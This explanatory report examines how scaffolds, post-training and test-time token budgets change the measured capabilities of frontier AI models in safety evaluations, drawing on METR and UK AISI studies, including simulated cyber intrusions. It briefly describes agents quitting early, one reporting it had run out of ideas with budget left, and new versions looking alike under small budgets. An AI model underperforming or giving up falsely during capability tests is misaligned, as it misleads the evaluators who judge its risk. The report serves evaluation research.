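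METR then put what it called "nontrivial effort" into improving the scaffold. The score rose from 30% to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model, so an evaluator can easily lower a score by choosing an unsuitable scaffold.

Each of the later scores had a margin of error of about 6 points. If the two errors were independent, the margin on the difference would be √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5 points, so the true gain from METR's work could be anything from nothing to about 16 points. The actual margin is probably narrower because both agents attempted the same tasks. The result still doesn't rule out a gain large enough to matter, since 16 points would be more than half of the starting score.

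An evaluator who tested only the base model and applied the result to the June 2023 version would have missed five-sixths of that version's measured ability, even though the two shared a base model. Testing the June version itself with a plain scaffold would have given a result much closer to what METR could get from it after further work. METR concluded that evaluators should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before they test it. It also tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise a model's ability dramatically once a competent developer has done this.

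#### Why the figures could be too high or too low

METR chose tasks that it expected to separate these agents. It included some task families only after an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded at least once. Including more tasks that every agent could do, or that none could, would probably have shown smaller differences. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and more work might have raised its 5% result and narrowed the gap.

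Other features of the experiment could have made the gains look too small. OpenAI had probably done less to improve its models on dangerous tasks than on the ordinary tasks in the test, so outsiders might be able to improve them more on dangerous tasks. METR had to fine-tune GPT-4 through OpenAI's service, which allowed only training on examples and probably did not adjust all the weights. METR also left out several obvious techniques, such as training the agent on recordings of people doing similar tasks.

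Another weakness of the comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo is that METR designed most of its improvements for GPT-4 and then applied them to the older model. GPT-3.5 Turbo might have scored higher if METR had put equal effort into improvements for it. The gap between the two models would then be smaller, and the gain from OpenAI's post-training would be larger than that gap.

### What outside evaluators found later

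METR encountered the problem again when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, later in 2024. In a preliminary evaluation, METR found that neither exceeded the best public model it had already tested, but it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR slightly modified its usual scaffold for o1-preview and o1, and METR originally developed Triframe for o1-preview. METR staff said a few days of work had substantially improved o1-preview as an agent.

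One of them also estimated that, with earlier models, a small amount of effort could fix about half of the failures METR classed as spurious. Suppose an agent fails 60 of 100 tasks and 40 of those failures are spurious. Fixing half of them could raise its score from 40% to as much as 60%. An evaluator with only a few days to test a new model might report 40%, while users with months to work on it could reach 60%.

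Evaluators also often have to test an unfinished version. OpenAI gave METR an earlier checkpoint of o1 rather than the model it released. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government institutes, described their tests of o1 as "a partial assessment of model capabilities at a particular point in time".

Scaffolds made a larger difference in tests by UK AISI. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses SWE-bench, a public set of software-engineering problems, to compare the strongest model in a simple loop with the strongest agent built by outside developers. In late 2024, the better scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, even the newest models in a simple loop had not matched the best agent built on the previous generation of models. A model's release date was therefore a poor guide to what people could do with it.

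The two groups had begun to converge by AISI's most recent tests. AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds now mattered less, the benchmark had become too easy, or developers had not yet adapted their scaffolds to the newest models. SWE-bench measures ordinary programming, but techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that better scaffolds also consistently improved scores on AISI's cyber tests, which measure a dangerous capability.

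#### Claude Code and Codex

By 2026, AI companies had put a great deal of effort into commercial scaffolds for programming, and some people doubted that METR's general-purpose scaffolds could still show a model's full ability. METR therefore tested two of the commercial scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half of the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it.

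METR recalculated each comparison many times with resampled results to allow for chance. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex than with Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR had also seen no major improvement when it tried such scaffolds with a few earlier models.

The commercial scaffolds suited work that people normally check as it proceeds, but METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work by offering to do more if the user wished, although there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once finished a four-step plan and submitted a poor answer instead of trying another approach. METR thought that small changes, such as prompting the agents not to give up early, might improve them moderately.

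METR corrected some scores because its software had rejected right answers that contained extra spaces or line breaks. Without the correction, the commercial scaffolds would have looked worse than they were.

Preliminary results also suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe, while GPT-5 did better with Triframe. If so, an evaluator who used ReAct for both would draw out more of Opus 4.5's ability than of GPT-5's. The same could happen with two versions of one model if the developer had trained the newer one to work with different tools.

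Changes to other parts of a test can also change an estimate. According to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, METR's time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.5 rose about 11%, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, when METR added tasks and changed its testing software in January 2026. The model was the same, so a company comparing an old version's earlier estimate with a new version's later one could mistake a change in the test for progress.

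#### Agents that stop too early

Simple changes can still help recent models a great deal on some tasks. In 2026, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to work out a hidden judge's taste in poetry. It wrote instructions for a smaller model, which produced the poems. Opus 4.6 could request a limited number of scores from the judge. When the limit was high, it usually stopped with many requests unused.

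The researchers told the agent that high scores were possible and gave it general advice about running experiments. Whenever it tried to finish, they also replaced it with a fresh copy that received a summary of the work so far. Together, these changes roughly doubled its score. Telling the agent to work harder was much less effective. In 13 of 15 such runs, it eventually reported that it had run out of useful ideas, with more than half of its allowance left on average.

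The task was harmless and unusual, and the agent benefited from knowing that a high score was possible, which an attacker might not know. But stopping early can also hide ability in dangerous tasks. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss on security challenges, the model abandoned promising approaches too soon.

#### Making elicitation repeatable

Because results depend heavily on the evaluator's choices, UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives AISI researchers a checklist that includes establishing a baseline, running a pilot study, keeping practice tasks separate from test tasks, and reporting failed attempts as well as successful ones. AISI says current elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. A prompt that worked on one version may therefore need reworking for the next.

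Elicitation can also make a score too high. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns of overfitting, in which evaluators adapt their prompts so closely to one test that the gain disappears on others. The network recommends recording every change and its effect.

It also distinguishes between how evaluators score answers and how they obtain them. Evaluators should use the same scoring rules for every model they compare, but they may need different prompts for different models to find the most each can do. Comparisons between versions would be more useful if evaluators published two scores for the new version, one with the old scaffold and one with the best scaffold found for the new version. The difference would show how much of an apparent improvement came from elicitation.

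### Expressing gains as training compute

It is hard to compare a gain of 8 points on one test with a doubling on another. Davidson and colleagues tried to solve this with the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute *C* performs as well with an enhancement as a model trained with *C*′ does without it, then:

compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ ÷ *C*

A gain of 5 means the enhancement helped as much as training with five times the compute. Most of the surveyed enhancements had gains above 5 on at least one benchmark, and some had gains above 20.

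| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time training cost, as a share of the original training | Cost of each answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | more than 13 on factual questions | about 0.01% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | more than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
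| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | at least 9 on several benchmarks | none | up to 10 times |
| A second model that chooses among 100 answers | more than 26 on mathematics problems | about 0.05% | about 200 times |
| An agent that searches through possible actions | more than 10 on programming | none | about 80 times |

The programming agent in the last row is the closest to a modern scaffold. With it, GPT-3.5 outperformed GPT-4 with a simple prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so the agent improved performance on that benchmark by more than a tenfold increase in training compute would have.

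#### A tenfold scaffold and a fourfold trigger

Suppose a company must rerun its dangerous-capability tests when its newest model was trained with four times the compute of the last model it tested. Anthropic's earlier trigger used the same multiple, alongside its six-month limit. The company trains a model with compute *C*, tests it and releases it. An outside developer then builds a scaffold with a compute-equivalent gain of 10.

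The model now performs as if the company had trained it with 10*C*, two and a half times the level that would require new tests. Its training compute is still *C*, so the trigger doesn't apply. If the company then trains a new version with 3*C*, the trigger still doesn't apply, but with the scaffold that version might perform like one trained with about 30*C*, if the two gains multiply.

A company could include scaffolds in its trigger by counting their compute-equivalent gains. But to measure those gains, it would have to run many of the tests that the trigger was supposed to make unnecessary.

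#### Why the measure is rough

The gain depends heavily on the task. Fine-tuning a model to use several tools gave a gain of more than 20 times on factual questions but no significant improvement in translation, even though one of the tools was a translator. Combining better training data with voting among many answers gave an estimated gain of about 6 times on one set of mathematics problems and 1.2 million times on a harder set. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these figures implausibly high.

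Estimated gains can be large because the estimates often extend a trend far beyond the data. In one example, GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 on a question-answering test, with about ten times the compute. The agent that searches through possible actions improved on a simpler agent by 39 points. If every 15 points corresponds to ten times the compute, that improvement is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400. But the trend is based on only two models, and nobody had trained one with 400 times the compute to check it.

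A high figure can also mean that more training compute hardly helps on a particular test, so even a small improvement looks equivalent to an enormous training run. The measure doesn't work when a model can't do the task at all without a scaffold, since no amount of pre-training would let a model repair a server it couldn't send commands to. Davidson and colleagues also relied on results that other researchers had chosen to publish, which probably favoured tests where the enhancements worked well.

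METR's experiment allows another rough estimate, this time by converting score gains into compute. OpenAI's post-training raised GPT-4's score by 26 points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. If that step took ten times the compute, the 8 points from METR's scaffolds were equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of about 10^(8/26), or 2. A gain of 16 points, near the top of the plausible range, would be equivalent to a factor of about 4. By this estimate, OpenAI's post-training would easily have passed a fourfold trigger, while METR's scaffolds probably would not have. The compute figures for both models are outside estimates, so these factors show only the likely scale.

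AISI writes that elicitation can improve a model about as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute. This range closely matches the one Davidson and colleagues reported, so AISI's claim may rest on the same evidence.

### How large a safety margin?

Evaluators can allow in advance for possible later gains from better elicitation. In an example protocol for testing autonomous agents, METR (2024) proposed adjusting a measured score for the gains that further training or several months of elicitation might bring. The developer would then compare the adjusted score with the level at which it needs stronger safeguards. The adjustment would depend on the decision, so a company that planned to publish its weights would need to allow for other people's fine-tuning as well as their scaffolds.

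METR's protocol sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes, and each higher level covers tasks four times as long. Evaluators average the success rates within each level and add the averages to get *L*. The agent's score, a kind of time horizon, is 4^*L* minutes.

Suppose an agent succeeds at 100%, 90%, 60% and 25% of the tasks in the first four levels and fails all the longer ones. These rates add up to 2.75, which corresponds to a horizon of about 45 minutes. With a better scaffold, the rates rise to 100%, 100%, 80% and 40%, and the agent also completes 5% of tasks at the next level. The total is now 3.25 and the horizon is about 90 minutes. If the company required stronger safeguards at a horizon of one hour, the original test would have wrongly put the agent below that limit. To avoid the mistake, the company would have had to add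 a margin of at least a third to the measured horizon.

METR did not recommend a general margin and said it had no overall mapping from scores to safeguards "that we feel able to defend". It offered only what it called a very conservative limit: if an agent scored below one hour, using the model or training a successor with up to four times the compute was unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. METR calculates its newer time horizons differently, but an estimate of more than five hours for Opus 4.5 suggests that leading models score too high for this limit to be useful.

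Davidson and colleagues suggested building a margin into the pass mark. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in as few as 10% of attempts, and a capability threshold as reached if the model passed half of the tasks. Davidson and colleagues also thought that a company might need a smaller margin if it monitored how customers used a model and could stop a dangerous enhancement, which it can't do once the weights are public.

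The evidence does not support one fixed margin. METR found no significant gain from two heavily developed commercial scaffolds, while OpenAI's post-training had multiplied the base model's score by six. In the case Barnett and Thiergart cite, a new scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 66 points. A margin large enough to cover that gain would put many harmless models above their limits, but one based on METR's 8 points would have been far too small. Anthropic removed its fixed buffer in 2024 for similar reasons.

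Uncertainty in the original measurement also takes up part of any margin. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes, so a scaffold that doubled the central estimate would leave it inside that range. METR nevertheless judged the model a low-risk improvement on GPT-5. It carried over its earlier conclusion that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or models that copy themselves and operate independently. It supported this conclusion with the new measurement and a check that found no important change in the model's design, its training incentives or the resources available to it.

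Evaluators could instead set a margin for each model and task, based on how much recent elicitation had helped. Under METR's guidelines, they would declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically and that their margin is large enough. Another team could then try to beat the score, and researchers could later compare the predicted ability with what people achieved. Repeating these checks across several versions would show whether the margins had been too small.

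If a developer's own team can't find large gains in a month, METR considers that moderately good evidence that others won't find them easily. The team might still have missed a simple trick. General progress in building agents could also make gains that are hard to achieve today much easier later, so the same safety margin becomes less protective the longer a company relies on the test.

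## Test-time compute

An agent with the same weights and scaffold can get different scores depending on how long it is allowed to work. Evaluators usually limit test-time compute to a set number of tokens, so a score describes a model's performance under that limit. Applying the score to a later version assumes that the limit constrains both versions equally.

In 2026, AISI found that larger test-time compute budgets tended to help newer models more than older ones, so two versions can perform similarly when tested with a small budget but differently with a large one. The effect was large in cybersecurity and mathematics, and close to zero on a medical benchmark.

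### Why small budgets hide long tasks

An agent uses tokens whenever it reads a result, plans or acts, and longer tasks need more steps. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises the institute's work up to July 2026, compares the tokens agents used with the time skilled people needed on 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. Token use rose with human time, even counting only the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task. Roughly, a task that takes a skilled person a minute took agents thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions, while a week-long task would take billions.

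Suppose an agent needs a million tokens for each hour a task would take a person, and the evaluator stops it at 2.5 million. It can finish one-hour and two-hour tasks but will fail every task longer than two and a half hours, however skilled it is. With 10 million tokens, it could also finish four-hour and eight-hour tasks. The evaluator might conclude that the agent had become four times as capable, although only the token limit had changed.

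AISI found that no model could complete The Last Ones, a simulated 20-hour network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model.

An agent that uses many tokens isn't necessarily inefficient, because its task may be large. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates models that take on larger tasks from models that spend more compute on the same amount of work. A fixed token limit penalises an agent in both cases, even though people also take longer over larger jobs.

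In a review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) writes *s*(*x*) for the score an agent reaches after using an amount *x* of tokens, time or money. Plotting *s*(*x*) against *x* gives a capability curve, but most tests report only one point on it. One point is enough if the curve has already levelled off, but if it is still rising, the score is only a lower limit on what the model could do with more.

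A large allowance also helps only if the agent uses it. PostTrainBench gives agents 10 hours to improve a small language model, but some stopped after two to four hours on average, according to joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*. Longer runs tended to score higher.

### AISI's budget studies

AISI published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* in March 2026. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, each reran some of their private cyber tests with unusually large budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used compaction or a similar method, which condenses the earlier part of a long attempt so the agent can continue beyond the amount of text it can read at once.

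Recent models improved when given token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models also improved, but less.

Success rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. Further gains soon require far more tokens. At the same rate, another 25 points would take 1.25 billion.

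#### Seven benchmarks

The March study covered only cybersecurity. In June, AISI researchers extended the work to other fields in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026). They tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Adding existing results from two cyber benchmarks brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks, though only GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 have results on all seven.

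The main experiment used the same simple scaffold throughout and gave each model ten attempts at each task. In five attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer it submitted was right. In the other five, it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. The model could keep submitting until it ran out of tokens or began repeating itself, and a single right answer counted as success.

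The table compares the budgets evaluators normally use with the larger ones in this experiment. Where normal budgets vary, the gain is calculated relative to the highest.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
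| TerminalBench | Tasks at a computer's command line | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is between one and two problems.

AISI's July summary reports larger gains in software engineering because its starting budget was lower. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. Some evaluators already allow 7 million or 16 million tokens on these benchmarks, and most of the improvement comes before that point. An evaluator who allowed only 1 million would miss it. The summary also reports a gain of about 22% on mathematics and academic questions, with a limit of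 5 million tokens for Humanity's Last Exam.

In some cases even the largest budgets were too small to show where performance levels off. McFadyen and colleagues report that all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, all ten on the short cyber tasks at 50 million, and three of five on The Last Ones at 100 million.

On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The models had no tools and little to check their answers against, whereas a programmer can run the code and a hacker can see whether an attack worked. This may explain the difference, but the scaffold or the grading could also have hidden an improvement. If the lack of feedback is the reason, extra tokens would improve performance more on dangerous tasks that give clear feedback, such as breaking into a computer, than on questions that depend on knowing a fact.

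#### Results from other researchers

A study by Lyptus Research, a safety research company, found a similar effect in cybersecurity. With 2 million tokens per task, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded half of the time at tasks that take experts about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that when the researchers reran GPT-5.3 Codex's failures with 10 million tokens, the estimated length of tasks it could complete half of the time rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Some of that rise may come from the second attempt rather than the larger budget.

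Other studies found no benefit. *AcademiClaw* (2026) tested six models on 80 tasks and found that attempts that used more tokens did not score higher. However, agents may use more tokens on tasks they find hard, which could hide a benefit from larger budgets. To measure the effect of a budget, evaluators need to vary the limit on the same task. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, did vary the length of reasoning, and built tasks on which models did worse when they reasoned for longer.

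### One long attempt or many short ones

An evaluator with a budget of 10 million tokens can run one attempt of 10 million or ten attempts of 1 million. In a long attempt, the agent can build on its earlier work and correct its mistakes. Several short attempts let it start over, which helps if it tends to commit early to a bad idea.

If each short attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But if the task needs at least 3 million tokens, all ten short attempts will fail, while a single long attempt might succeed.

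McFadyen and colleagues compared spending each benchmark's full token budget on one attempt with splitting it among ten. Splitting it raised the success rate from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-Bench Pro, where each attempt needs many steps. On HealthBench, the share of cases with at least one good answer rose from 50.1% to 78.4%, although letting a single attempt run longer had barely helped. Someone still has to pick out the good answer, which a patient asking for medical advice may be unable to do.

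Newer models gained less from splitting the token budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A test that uses many short attempts could therefore understate the improvement from an old version to its successor, even if both had the same total number of tokens.

Splitting a token budget into a few medium sessions can also work best. On a shape-packing puzzle with 100 million tokens available, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that three medium sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short ones by 355. On the usual scale for Elo, a rating system best known from chess, the three-session agent would be expected to produce the better solution about 82% of the time against the one long session and 89% against the ten short ones.

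### When a cheap test makes two versions look alike

AISI estimates the length of cyber task that a model can complete 80% of the time, a stricter standard than the 50% that METR uses for its headline figures. It estimates that this time horizon rises at the current frontier from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Older models gained less from the same increase in tokens.

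In a hypothetical example with two versions of a model, the later version gains as much from the larger budget as AISI estimates for frontier models, and the earlier version gains less.

| Budget per task | Earlier version's horizon | Later version's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 50 million tokens | 5 hours | 14 hours |

If the company requires stronger safeguards at 8 hours, the later version needs them and the earlier one does not. A test with 2.5 million tokens would show no difference between the two versions. The EU's condition that a new model score no higher on light-weight benchmarks could also fail to detect such a difference if the company ran those benchmarks with a small token budget.

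Real models have shown a similar pattern. AISI found GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, but on long simulated attacks it only matched the older Opus 4.5. Anyone who ran only the short tasks would have overestimated GLM-5.2, so the error can go in either direction.

A larger spending budget can widen the gap between models, as a larger token budget can. FrontierML, a benchmark of 21 long tasks from Induction Labs, gives agents a fixed sum to spend on computing and data. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.4 with $10 and 58.8 with $200, while Kimi K3.1 Pro rose only from 25.5 to 29.6. Opus 5.5's lead grew from about 20 points to about 29.

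Very hard tests can also stop distinguishing between versions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Because both Astra models succeeded every time, the test can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a better hacker than GPT-6 Astra.

#### How reliable is the 14-hour estimate?

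The longest of AISI's short cyber tasks takes an expert 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in the test. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that only six tasks take eight hours or longer and that few people have been timed on them. At the time, AISI considered the models' success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap too high to calculate a horizon. It later used a form of regression that can produce an estimate even when success rates are that high. The increase from 2 hours is good evidence of a large effect, but the true figure at 50 million tokens could be well above or below 14 hours.

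Researchers also disagree about why newer models benefit more. AISI reported in its July summary that newer models turn extra compute into larger gains. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found no consistent trend in how much models gain per token, but found that newer models start from higher scores and can use more tokens before their scores level off. On either account, a fixed compute budget that was large enough for an old version may be too small for a new one.

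MIRI also estimates that a developer can make up for a tenfold cut in training compute with about 25 times as much compute at test time. At that rate, the 20-fold increase from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is equivalent to using about 8.5 times as much training compute. As with scaffolds, such an increase would not set off a retesting trigger based on training compute.

#### Two different growth rates

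In February 2026, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon of the best models, measured with 2.5 million tokens per task, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model changed the estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate did not include Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which both did much better than the trend predicted.

The July summary reports that, for models released over the previous year, the trend in horizon length was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. For example, if the horizon doubled three times in a year on the small budget, it would double 4.8 times on the large one, becoming about 28 times as long instead of 8. A test with a small budget can therefore understate how much recent versions have improved, as well as how capable each one is.

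Dividing 4.7 months by 1.6 to get a doubling time of 2.9 months would be wrong. The 4.7-month estimate covers models from late 2024 to early 2026, while the 60% comparison covers a later set that only partly overlaps with it. The 60% figure compares two budgets within that later set and does not measure how the trend at either budget relates to the earlier trend.

### Objections to testing with large budgets

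#### Feedback that real users may not have

In real use, nobody tells a model after every attempt whether its answer is right. Such feedback matters more on some benchmarks than on others. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that the larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it. On FrontierMath, the gains were nearly equal, at 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without it.

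Their scoring was generous even without feedback, because a model succeeded if any of its answers was right, and a user wouldn't know which one to trust. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro.

The objection is weaker in cybersecurity, where the target provides feedback. An attacker can see whether a password works or a program has crashed. But repeated attempts may alert defenders, and AISI's earlier simulated networks had no active defences. A large compute budget may therefore help less in a real attack on a well-defended company than these tests suggest.

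#### Cost

So far, the cost of large token budgets has been modest for a government institute or a major developer. In the March study, an attempt with up to 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 71 short cyber tasks in the June paper would cost about $3,550. The cost rises quickly with more models, longer tasks and several kinds of elicitation. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026), some tests now need hundreds of millions of tokens.

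Cost matters for judging risk as well as for planning tests, because fewer attackers can afford a capability that costs a million dollars to use. Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose 100 attempts at $2 each produce one success, 100 at $10 produce 25, and 100 at $50 produce 30. The cost per success is $200, $40 and about $167, respectively. An attacker who can keep trying pays the least per success at $10 per attempt, although the model shows the most ability at $50.

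GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest simulated break-in to Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A real attack could cost far more, because in the simulation OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave the model a head start.

Prices also fall over time. If a task costs $5,000 today and the price per token drops tenfold, the same model can do it for $500. If a model was judged safe because its dangerous use was too expensive, that judgment can therefore become outdated even if the model never changes.

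#### Tasks on which newer models do worse

A newer version with a higher average score may still be worse at particular tasks. AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. For example, if an old version solves 50 of 100 tasks and its successor solves 60, the successor might solve 25 new tasks but fail 15 that the old version solved.

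Such losses suggest that small budgets don't always understate progress. Evaluators also can't assume a new version will succeed wherever the old one did. If the lost tasks include an essential step in an attack, the new version may be less dangerous in that respect. But if the old version is still available, an attacker could use it for that step and the new version for the rest.

Some of the losses may be due to chance. If two equally good models each succeed at a task half the time, and evaluators give each five attempts, the newer model will score lower about 38% of the time. AISI had not published the full analysis as of July, so it is unclear how many of the losses would remain after more attempts.

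### Reporting curves and choosing budgets

The simplest remedy is to publish the capability curve. Evaluators can often produce it without extra runs by recording how many tokens each successful attempt had used by the time it succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing versions over the same wide range of budgets, with the same rules about feedback and repeated answers. METR says agents should ideally be told their budget in advance, since a person would also plan differently for a day's work than for a week's.

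Readers often can't tell what compute budget produced a score. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 published sources for the five main benchmarks, including developers' system cards and public leaderboards, and 42 gave no token limit.

AISI is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for its tests. Evaluators would raise the budget until a model stops solving new tasks, so that any remaining failure is better evidence that the model lacks the ability. They would need to repeat this for each version, because models have been levelling off at increasingly high budgets. For the hardest cyber tests, this minimum might be larger than any budget yet tried.

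AISI already saves some compute by repeating each question only as often as necessary. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool that stops repeating a question once its result is precise enough, and continues for longer when success is rare. In an example with 200 questions and ten planned attempts at each, the tool cut 57% to 97% of the 2,000 attempts without changing the overall conclusions. Evaluators could use the saved compute for longer attempts at the hardest tasks.

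The most ambitious proposal is to forecast the results of large tests from small ones. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues modelled how many tokens an agent needs for each task, instead of fitting a line to the average score. Using 20 runs capped at 1 million tokens, they could tell successive generations of models apart. The full test had five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, or up to 26.75 billion in total.

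This could warn evaluators that two versions differ, before they pay for the full test. It can't yet replace that test, because Jorgensen and colleagues also found that new models solve new tasks that are hard to predict from limited data and older models.
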